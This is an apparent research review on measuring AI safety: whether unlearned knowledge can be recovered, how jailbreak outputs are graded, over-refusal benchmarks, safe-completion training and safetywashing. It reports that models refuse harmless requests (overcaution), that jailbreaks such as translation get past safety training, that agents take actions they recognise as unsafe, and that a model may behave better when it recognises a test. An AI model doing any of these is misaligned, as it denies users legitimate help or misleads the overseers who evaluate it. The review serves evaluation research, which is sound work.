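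Retraining a model to test whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered may teach it the answers. Researchers tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a model released too early to have learned about those authors from TOFU. After fine-tuning on some multiple-choice questions about the authors, the model did significantly better on questions it had not seen. The set has ten questions per author, but if no author appears in both groups of questions, the model must have picked up regularities in how the benchmark was written. A researcher who ran the same test on an unlearned model could easily mistake this improvement for recovered knowledge.

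Prompts can also add information. Some researchers use a computer search to find a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when they put it before every question. Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

A choice among four options takes 2 bits. An earlier search had reached about 55% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, of which there are just under 1,300. Specifying the correct answers to 55% of them would take about

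1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The string could therefore, in principle, contain all the answers that the model got right.

This calculation shows only how much information the string could hold. The earlier researchers had searched for it using fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to hundreds of others. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then used that model and seven questions to find a string. Putting the string before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the string carried knowledge from the overfitted model to the ordinary one, but it might instead have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had. To tell these explanations apart, they would need to compare the string with one found using a model that had not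 seen the answers.

The answer format also matters a great deal. With a string of this kind, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the biology questions, but its accuracy was 26.3% when it had to write the answer itself. Similarly, retraining restored accuracy when researchers compared the probabilities of the four letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly for models unlearned with a method called NPO.

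Even the ranking of methods depended on the answer format. Feng and colleagues measured how often a short addition to the prompt could produce the right answer. When the model answered by choosing a letter, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly. When it wrote out the answer, RMU lowered the rate but NPO raised it above the original model's.

Tests can also understate how much a model still knows. Retraining tends to need fewer examples when they have the same format as the data used for unlearning. An evaluator who doesn't know that format may retrain a model, see little change and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

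### Their remedies and how far the criticism reaches

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. A test should add as little information to the model as possible, and it should cover the ways in which people will use the model. They make three practical recommendations:

- Researchers should state how much information a test could add, and set a limit on it.
- They should report results for every answer format in a table, because a model that still gives the forgotten information in another format has not unlearned it.
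- They should check whether the model can still reproduce its training text. If it can, unlearning has failed, but if it can't, the result is inconclusive.

They acknowledge testing only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks. Their experiments show that the flaws exist, but not how common they are.

The criticism applies most strongly to prompts found by computer search and to retraining on data that resemble the test, and much less to retraining on a handful of harmless examples. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a case in which such retraining raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. The retrained model answered some 400 more questions correctly, and a handful of examples can't contain that many answers. The result doesn't show whether the model could also have written those answers out.

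The split-fact test is meant to keep retraining from teaching the model the answers it is tested on, but the TOFU result suggests that facts about different people may not be independent in practice. The best check is to run the test on a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger could do this for the birthdays, where such a model scored only 31.2%, but not for WMDP, because all their models had learned some of that biology in pretraining.

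### A model that never saw the material

The ideal reference for unlearning is a model trained in the same way on the same data, but without the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls such retraining infeasible for modern language models, which is why evaluators rely on proxies. It is possible at a smaller scale, though. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

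The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stronger version removed all of them, over 8% of the pretraining documents. The weaker version used a classifier during the last stage of training to put back flagged documents that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. No filter catches everything, so the models may still have seen a very small amount of the material.

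O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with circuit breaking, a method that alters a trained model to scramble its activations on the target subject. Circuit breaking produced slightly lower accuracy than filtering on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. The filtered models scored lower, at about chance level, on a version that required completing the answer without lettered options.

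They then fine-tuned all the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' accuracy on WMDP didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Ranking the methods by their original multiple-choice accuracy would have put circuit breaking, which only suppressed the knowledge, above filtering, which had kept the model from learning it.

This comparison is also evidence against part of Feng and colleagues' argument. If unrelated text could teach the answers to WMDP questions, the filtered models should have improved too. They didn't, so in this experiment the circuit-breaking models were recovering knowledge they already had.

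The filtered models also resisted learning the excluded subject when O’Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with the best methods applied after training, which previous researchers had undone within several hundred steps or fewer. Learning the subject from scratch is evidently slow, so when an unlearned model regains the same knowledge after brief training, the training has probably revealed something already in the weights.

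The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, so even a perfect measure of what a model knows would not fully measure how much harm it could help someone do. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no defense that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. They also note that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms, though collecting suitable text might be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing.

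Their results also suggest that a rise in multiple-choice accuracy can overstate recovery, even in a model that had very little to recover. Directly altering a filtered model's internal activations was surprisingly effective at raising its multiple-choice accuracy, but didn't work when the model had to complete the answer. They suspect that the alteration taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

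### Comparing unlearning metrics with one another

Unlearning researchers use many metrics besides multiple-choice accuracy, and these can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that had to forget which language an invented author writes in. The probability it gave to the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with that answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but its response still contained the key word, "English". The model seems not to have forgotten, though one that had never heard of the author might also guess English.

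In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on small Llama models they had trained, 30 on data that included certain TOFU facts and 30 on similar data without them. A metric's faithfulness is its AUC for distinguishing the two groups, where 0.5 is chance.

They also measured the metrics' robustness on roughly 400 models from eight unlearning methods, keeping only those that a metric classed as unlearned and that were still useful. They stored each model's weights at lower precision, which can't add knowledge, and separately retrained it on the forget set. A metric scored lower if its knowledge score jumped when precision was reduced, or if it rose faster during retraining than it did for a model that had never been trained on the facts.

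A year later, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the exercise with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. They changed the rule for robustness so that a metric also lost marks for falling. A metric based on wording, for example, may fall because lower precision has made the model's writing worse, when its knowledge is the same. The overall scores below combine faithfulness and robustness:

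| Metric | What it measures | Overall, Dorna and colleagues | Overall, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | How little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact Memorization | The share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts exactly | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth Ratio | The probability of wrong answers relative to the right one | 0.73 | 0.54 |
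| Paraphrased ROUGE | Overlap in wording when someone rephrases the question | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | Whether the original model can still read the answer from the unlearned model's activations | not tested | 0.95 |

Extraction Strength did well in both studies. Truth Ratio dropped from third to ninth among the 12 metrics that both tested, even though its faithfulness was 0.95 each time. The studies used different models, but much of the drop probably comes from the new rule. The ranking therefore depends on what evaluators think a good metric should do.

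The Unlearning Depth Score is the metric that Lee and colleagues developed. They copy activations at one layer from another model into the original model and measure how much the log-probability of the forgotten answer falls. They do this once with a model that never saw the answer and once with the unlearned model. Suppose the first copy lowers the log-probability by 2.0 and the second by 0.5. The score for that layer is

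0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25

This means unlearning achieved only a quarter of the effect of never having seen the answer. The full score is a weighted average over the layers that matter, with more weight on those where the first copy had a larger effect.

The measure is sensible because it doesn't rely only on the model's output. But it ranked first in a comparison that its developers designed, using a rule they had changed, so an independent replication would be valuable. It also requires a model that was never trained on the material. Researchers can easily train one when the forget set consists of invented authors, but doing so takes a lot of compute when the original model learned the material in pretraining.

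Dorna and colleagues also show that unlearning can reduce a model's apparent knowledge too much. They scored forgetting from 0 to 1, and the reference model, which had never seen the facts, got 0.31. Gradient difference scored highest, at 0.97, but it had pushed the model well past the state it was meant to reproduce. An unlearned model should match the reference model's score, and without a reference model that target is unknown.

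*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies similar tests to 13 metrics for models that handle both images and text. BLEU ranked first and ROUGE-L second, and both measure overlap in wording. But the version of ROUGE that Dorna and colleagues tested on text models had only moderate faithfulness, so the best metric for one kind of model may be a poor choice for another.

The comparisons on text models are also limited because they use facts from TOFU, which the models learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that two of their three methods removed fine-tuned facts much more successfully than facts from pretraining, so a metric that works well on TOFU's invented authors may not work as well on hazardous biology. Researchers could test this by running the metrics on the filtered models and their unfiltered counterparts, which O'Brien and colleagues have released.

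### What each result allows a scorer to conclude

| Test | If the answers come back | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The original forget-set questions | Unlearning has failed, if accuracy is well above that of a model that never saw the material | The model doesn't give the answers in this format |
| Reworded, translated or few-shot questions | The model still has the knowledge, if accuracy is well above guessing | These particular prompts don't work |
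| Prompts found by computer search | Inconclusive, unless the same search fails on a model without the knowledge | This search didn't work |
| Retraining on unrelated text | Unlearning mostly suppressed the knowledge | Suppression is still possible, because other training might restore it |
| Retraining on some of a set of independent facts | The other facts were still in the weights | Removal is plausible, though the model could have hidden each fact separately |
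| The same retraining on a model that never saw the material | The retraining or the question format supplies some of the answers | Any recovery in the unlearned model came from its own weights |

Recovery is usually stronger evidence than a failure to recover, because one successful attempt can establish that a model has the knowledge, whereas repeated failures can't rule it out. The tests above also differ greatly in how much computing they need. Scoring the original questions takes very little, the split-fact test requires repeated fine-tuning, and the best reference requires training a model from scratch. Evidence that could support a claim of removal therefore takes much more computing than the accuracy figure that unlearning papers usually report.

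## Re-grading refusals and testing harmless requests

Refusals are easier to check than unlearning because researchers can read what the model wrote. But the refusal rate depends only on whether the model declined, so it can make a model look less safe for giving answers that would be useless to someone planning a crime, or safer for refusing people who have a good reason to ask.

### Answers that would not help an attacker

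Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published claim that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safety training 43% of the time. The published example broke off where GPT-4 seemed to be giving instructions for a bomb. The full responses contained no usable information about explosives.

Their rubric, described earlier, gives a refusal zero and marks any other response for how specific and convincing it is. To check it, they paid five people to rate responses to 60 forbidden prompts that they had rewritten with 17 jailbreaks. The responses came from four models. One was Dolphin, an open model whose developers had deliberately removed its safety training. Souly and colleagues added it because the other three gave too few harmful answers to test a grader on. They took the median of the five ratings as the truth for each of 1,361 responses, on a scale from 0 to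 1, and compared it with the scores from several automated graders:

| Grader | Average score minus human rating | Rank correlation with the human ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the response is a refusal | +0.354 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 marking harmfulness on a scale | +0.208 | +0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.10 |
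| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | +0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | +0.85 |

The phrase search overstated harm by nearly half the scale. It also ranked the jailbreaks in roughly the wrong order, so picking one at random would have been a better way to find the most dangerous jailbreak.

The moderation filter, by contrast, missed most of the harm. Its average error was 0.761 on responses that people rated as at least partly harmful.

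Souly and colleagues designed both the rubric and the test, which calls for some caution. But the classifier from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts from another group, did nearly as well, so the result doesn't depend on their rubric alone. A more serious limit is that a "convincing" answer can still be incorrect, and fluent but wrong instructions could get a high mark from the rubric and a human rater who doesn't know the subject.

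### Jailbreaks that make answers worse

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks damage a model's abilities while getting it to respond. In the first of two tests, they applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden prompts and gave the modified prompts to Dolphin, a model that answers forbidden prompts even without a jailbreak. Any difference between jailbreaks therefore had to come from the quality of Dolphin's answers. The jailbreaks that got the most responses out of safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin.

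Second, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions from MMLU with the same jailbreaks applied. Again, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower accuracy the most. This probably explains the negative correlations in the table, because a grader that checks only for refusals gives the highest scores to the jailbreaks that damage the answers most.

Better grading showed that most jailbreaks were weaker than their developers claimed, but the models were still far from safe. A few jailbreaks got good answers, and an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best response to each prompt would have averaged a score of at least 0.95 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the highest of 37 scores is more likely to be one that the grader set too high.

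### Willingness without knowledge

Souly and colleagues chose prompts that someone with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This makes responses easy to grade and safe to publish. It also means a perfect score is weak evidence that the model would help a criminal more than a search engine would.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tried to measure a model's dangerous knowledge separately from its tendency to answer. They asked knowledge-heavy questions without jailbreaks and tested how useful the models were for planning harmful tasks. Jailbreak success rates didn't match the models' knowledge, and language models acting as judges tended to base their verdicts on toxic wording. Yan and colleagues worry that a jailbroken model may invent something that sounds criminal, and that the judge may then mark it as dangerous.

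Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore pose different risks. A model that fails to refuse gives the user little information if its developer kept the subject out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biological threats, but if the model knows the subject well, a refusal may be all that keeps the user from getting the information. A scorer would need both the attack success rate and a knowledge test result to tell these cases apart.

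### Harmless requests that look harmful

To find mistaken refusals, researchers need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a 2024 benchmark, matches safe prompts with unsafe prompts of similar structure. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report that Llama 2 declined, saying it couldn't help harm any living being, "including a Python process". A model that refuses both this prompt and its unsafe match is probably reacting to the word "kill".

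*OR-Bench* (2024) uses a much larger pool of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as historical violence, medical procedures and computer security, along with a set of toxic prompts. It ranked models by refusal of toxic prompts almost exactly as AdvBench, an older set, did (rank correlation 0.991). Over-refusal was harder to check because developers had begun to use private test sets, so the researchers compared their results with the developers' own reports. Anthropic had claimed that Claude 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than before, but OR-Bench found a high over-refusal rate. Anthropic's later report on Claude 3.5 also indicated a high rate for Claude 3, which is decent evidence for the benchmark.

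FalseReject (2025) is designed to reduce over-refusal as well as measure it, so a good result means less for a model trained on similar prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduces MORBench, whose prompts lie close to the boundary between what models answer and what they refuse. Llama 2 models refused relatively few prompts from the OR-Bench pool but far more from MORBench, while DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate differed less between the two.

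These benchmarks don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests in ordinary use, because researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause refusals. But a test made up of ordinary requests can miss the problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that models with either of two jailbreak defences, Self-Reminder or RPO, refused under 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, the defences raised the refusal rate by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points. For much the same reason, the average MMLU score didn't show the losses in virology after unlearning.

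### Whether the two kinds of refusal rise together

In the OR-Bench results, models that refused more harmful requests usually also refused more harmless ones. The rank correlation across 32 models was 0.878, according to *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous paper under review.

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, found a similar pattern with newly generated prompts, which models could not have memorised. The figures they print for 14 models imply a rank correlation of about 0.78. Eight of those models are:

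| Model | Refusals or safe responses, harmful prompts | Refusals, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 7.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 0.0% |

Deniz and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that current training methods can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B did about equally well on harmful prompts, but Phi-4 refused 36 times as many harmless ones. Claude 4.5 scored only six points lower than Claude 3.5 on harmful prompts, while refusing a tenth as many harmless ones.

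Al Hasan and Biswas, by contrast, found a correlation of −0.032 across 21 open-weight models between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. If models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, this correlation should be clearly negative. They conclude that the two failures are effectively independent.

Much of this result depends on one model. Airavata, an Indian model with 7 billion parameters, refused 40.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while no other model refused more than about 11%. It also gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful prompts. Without Airavata, the correlation calculated from the results table is about −0.38, which is in the expected direction, but there are too few models to rule out chance.

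The studies also count different things. OR-Bench compares how often models refuse harmless prompts with how often they refuse harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas count a response to a harmful prompt as a failure only if its content is unsafe, so a model can do well by answering carefully instead of refusing. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. This difference in counting can't fully explain the studies' different results, because Deniz and colleagues also give credit for safe responses.

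Another likely cause is noise in the grading, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. The judges' over-refusal rates for the tested models had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful-answer rates had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge gave Llama 3.1 8B a harmful-answer rate of 0.11% and the other gave it 1.12%. One author also read 50 cases on which the judges supposedly disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge on 47 and the other on 41. Those numbers can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, so the check doesn't settle which judge to trust.

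The two rates probably do tend to rise together, but the exceptions are large enough that a scorer can't infer one from the other.

### A comparison with a cost for each error

Suppose a scorer tests two models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The rates below are the averages for two OpenAI models in *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* The example uses invented penalties of 5 for each harmful request answered and 1 for each harmless request refused.

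| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4 | 49 | 4 × 5 + 49 = 69 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 7 | 10 × 5 + 7 = 57 |

On harmful prompts, o4-mini has the better refusal rate, 96% against 90%. It does worse overall when the two kinds of error are given these weights, because it gives six fewer harmful answers but makes 42 more mistaken refusals.

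The result depends on the costs. If a harmful answer costs c, the two models are equal when

4c + 49 = 10c + 7

which gives c = 7. Above that, o4-mini is the better choice.

The break-even ratio also depends on how common each kind of request is. If people send B harmless but suspicious-looking requests for every H harmful ones, the ratio becomes 7B/H. With 20 such requests for each harmful one, a harmful answer would have to be more than 140 times as bad as a mistaken refusal for o4-mini to be the better model. That ratio is reasonable for help with a biological weapon but far too high for an insulting poem, so a scorer who gives every prompt in a harmful set the same weight will probably misjudge some of them badly.

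The calculation also treats every answer to a harmful request as fully useful. If GPT-4.1 Mini's ten answers averaged 0.4 on the StrongREJECT rubric, they would count as four full answers, and its total cost would fall from 57 to 27. Its lead over o4-mini would then grow from 12 to at least 22, even if o4-mini's four answers scored zero.

### Reasoning models under both measures

Reasoning models, such as o4-mini, write out a chain of thought before they answer. An earlier study of 32 models had used attack success rates to conclude that they are generally safer than ordinary models. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* tests this with a score that also counts mistaken refusals:

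calibration = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. In each of three runs, each model got 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless ones from OR-Bench.

Among the 17 models in the main comparison, o4-mini ranked third by refusal of harmful prompts but 16th by calibration. GPT-4.1 Mini ranked seventh by refusal and first by calibration. The paper also compares five reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. DeepSeek R1 was better calibrated than its counterpart, by 0.17, while o4-mini and Qwen3 235B were clearly worse than theirs, by 0.36 and 0.22 respectively. The differences in the other two pairs were too small to be confident about.

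Qwen3 is the most informative case, because its two versions share a base model and differ in whether thinking is on. With thinking off, it refused 6.7 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and answered 15.3 points more of the harmless ones, so it did better however the two kinds of error are weighted. The result for o4-mini is less certain. In the paper's own analysis, o4-mini slightly outscores GPT-4.1 Mini when harmful prompts get 90% of the weight, which is equivalent to setting c at 9 in the example above.

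The gap may also be confined to difficult prompts. In a smaller test, the harmless prompts were 25 real ChatGPT requests that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged by mistake. Both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini got a perfect calibration score. With so few prompts, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it should probably have detected a gap as large as 0.36.

Some of the labels are debatable too. One "harmful" prompt asks for a persuasive article in favour of fossil fuels, and one "harmless" prompt asks for a marketing tactic that slightly bends the truth. Many people would swap those labels. Refusal rates for HarmBench's misinformation prompts ranged from 29% to 84% among the reasoning models, and part of that range may reflect different views about which requests deserve a refusal rather than differences in safety.

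### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

Changing the grader caused an even larger reversal for GPT-5 Mini. The model refused 96% of harmful prompts and 78% of harmless ones when refusals were counted by searching for refusal phrases. Those figures fell to 60% and 3% when a language model judge counted a response as a refusal only if it gave no substantive answer. A likely reason is that GPT-5 Mini often declines part of a request and helps with the rest, as OpenAI had started training its models to do.

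In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why OpenAI changed its approach. They gave o3, an earlier reasoning model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one with blunter wording. Training the model to recognise bad intent had made its willingness to answer depend on phrasing, even though the information would be equally dangerous either way.

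Their alternative, safe-completion training, rewards the model for what its answer contains. One reward model scores how well the answer complies with OpenAI's safety policy (s), and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s

In an invented example, a full answer to a dangerous question might have helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview that leaves out the dangerous details might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. This reward therefore encourages the model to give as much help as the policy allows. If it can't safely help with the request, it can still get some reward by explaining why and suggesting alternatives.

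To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and made little difference to safety on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

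GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A refusal rate can't show this kind of improvement, because it counts a vague answer and a detailed one as equal failures.

The reported helpfulness score on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4 in the controlled comparison. But the scale gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point just by adding advice to its refusals. OpenAI also relaxed its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that the model previously had to withhold. The automated safety grader applied the relaxed policy, so some answers it passed as safe would probably have failed under the old rules.

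A human evaluation partly answers these concerns. Reviewers who had not seen the policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's response more helpful 30% of the time. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own method. The safe-completion model also did slightly worse on malicious requests for illicit help when scored by the automated grader, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

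Grading outputs measures something closer to the target property than counting refusals does, but it is harder. Someone has to decide how much detail is too much, and the two judges Al Hasan and Biswas used show how far graders can differ on that. Grading each response separately also can't detect a user who pieces together a dangerous answer from several acceptable ones.

### Requests for which refusal is the right measure

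Safe-completion training still teaches the model to refuse when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. When a user unambiguously asks for help with serious violence or a biological weapon, a refusal is very close to what safety researchers want. It gives the user no help with that request, however much the model knows. The grader doesn't have to judge whether the instructions would work, and a mistaken refusal does little harm because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask.

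A scorer can therefore give a refusal rate on such prompts most of the credit given to a direct measure, provided the grader reads the whole response. Deniz and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B sometimes opened with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. A search for refusal phrases could easily count such a response as a refusal. The credit also applies only to the kinds of wording tested. GPT-4o refused the StrongREJECT prompts when Souly and colleagues asked them plainly, but answered nearly all of them under at least one of the 37 jailbreaks.

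## Comparing safety scores across models and with conduct in use

The tests described so far change something, such as the grader, the questions or a model's weights, and check whether the score still holds up. Researchers can also learn about a metric without making such changes, by comparing safety scores across many models or by observing how a model with good scores behaves when it has tools and a hard task.

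### Separating safety from general capability

Larger models trained on more data do better on many tests, including some safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) is named for the practice of presenting such general improvements as progress on safety. The paper examines how much of each safety score is due to capability.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After rescaling every column to mean 0 and variance 1, they used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the set of benchmark weights that spreads the models out most. The capability score of model i is then

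capability score = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Among the models they list, it ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, where higher safety scores meant safer models.

Researchers often measure alignment with human preferences using MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Scores on both correlated with capability, at 0.787 for MT-Bench and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena. Their correlations with the amount of computing used in training were about the same, at 0.798 and 0.615.

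Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low. They also point out that two capability benchmarks typically correlate at 0.675, which makes Chatbot Arena, at 0.621, look like one more capability benchmark. This comparison is a little unfair, because 0.675 is for pairs of single benchmarks, each with its own noise, while 0.621 is for one benchmark and a summary of twelve. If the summary accounts for 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. MT-Bench comes close to that and Chatbot Arena is lower, though with only 26 models, the true figure for Chatbot Arena could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

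Other safety benchmarks did much better by this standard. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reuses the data, calls a group of them "safetywashing-proof". The group includes MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harm in text adventure games, and tests of sycophancy, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would fall in this group, so they recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark.

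A correlation can also be negative, meaning that more capable models score as less safe. A test like WMDP would probably show a negative correlation if low accuracy counted as safe, since models that know more in general also tend to know more about dangerous biology.

### Why a property that depends on capability may still matter

One objection is that safety may partly consist of capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. If an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files, it harms their owner even though the cause was incompetence.

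This is a good reason to keep measuring such properties, but a scorer has a narrower question, which is how much of an improvement to credit to an agenda. The relevant quantity is the gain beyond what greater capability would have brought anyway:

extra gain = change in safety score − b × change in capability score

Here b is the slope of a line fitted to safety scores against capability scores across models. If b is 6 and a new model's capability score rises by 1 while its safety score rises by 8 (invented figures), the capability gain accounts for 6 of the 8 points, and only the other 2 need another explanation. The slope matters as well as the correlation because when a safety score follows capability closely but hardly rises with it, developers can claim little safety progress from capability gains alone.

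Where possible, it is better to evaluate a safety method by applying it to only one of two copies of the same model, as OpenAI did in its controlled test of safe-completion training. If the treated copy is safer and no more capable, the method caused the improvement, even if the benchmark has a correlation of 0.787 with capability across other models.

The reverse mistake is to trust a benchmark because its correlation with capability is low. Random scores would also have a correlation of about zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't establish a benchmark's quality, so finding out whether it measures safety requires other evidence.

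### Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another

If two tests measure the same property, they should rank models in a similar order. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* reports very low correlations between many of the benchmarks in the "safetywashing-proof" group, although the three jailbreak tests clearly agree with each other.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a larger comparison, found the same pattern across 56 benchmarks, grouped by the concept each one is supposed to test. Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models consistently, but correlations among benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, safety detection or bias were often close to zero or negative. A scorer therefore can't treat one bias score as a substitute for another. The benchmarks may still be sound, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated properties.

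*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) comes closest to replicating *Safetywashing* for AI agents. It examines four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and measures general knowledge with MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. After adjusting for knowledge, it finds no link between any of three safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks. This is mildly reassuring, but with about 20 models, only a correlation of nearly 0.5 or more could have been distinguished from chance.

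One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks models to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records found). A program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Labelling every agent record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690, which implies that about 53% of the records are unsafe. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect refusal rate in the same way. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below 0.690, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

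The audit also shows that correlations based on only a few models can be unreliable. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of −0.64, which seemed to show a trade-off between recognising danger and refusing to cause it. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The first result was not statistically significant, since a rank correlation across seven models has to reach about 0.79 in either direction. The strongest agreement, +0.72, was between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT prompts with jailbreaks, both of which measure compliance with harmful requests.

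Agents may become less safe as they become more capable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports that on several of them, more capable models showed more autonomous misbehaviour or were more vulnerable to attack. On several, agents also recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. The review did not check these results, and 34 of the 40 benchmarks run in a sandbox, a closed environment that a capable model may recognise as artificial.

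### When a model recognises the test

A misbehaviour rate from a test is a guide to conduct in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. It may not if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the model's low deception rates, according to Fortune (2025).

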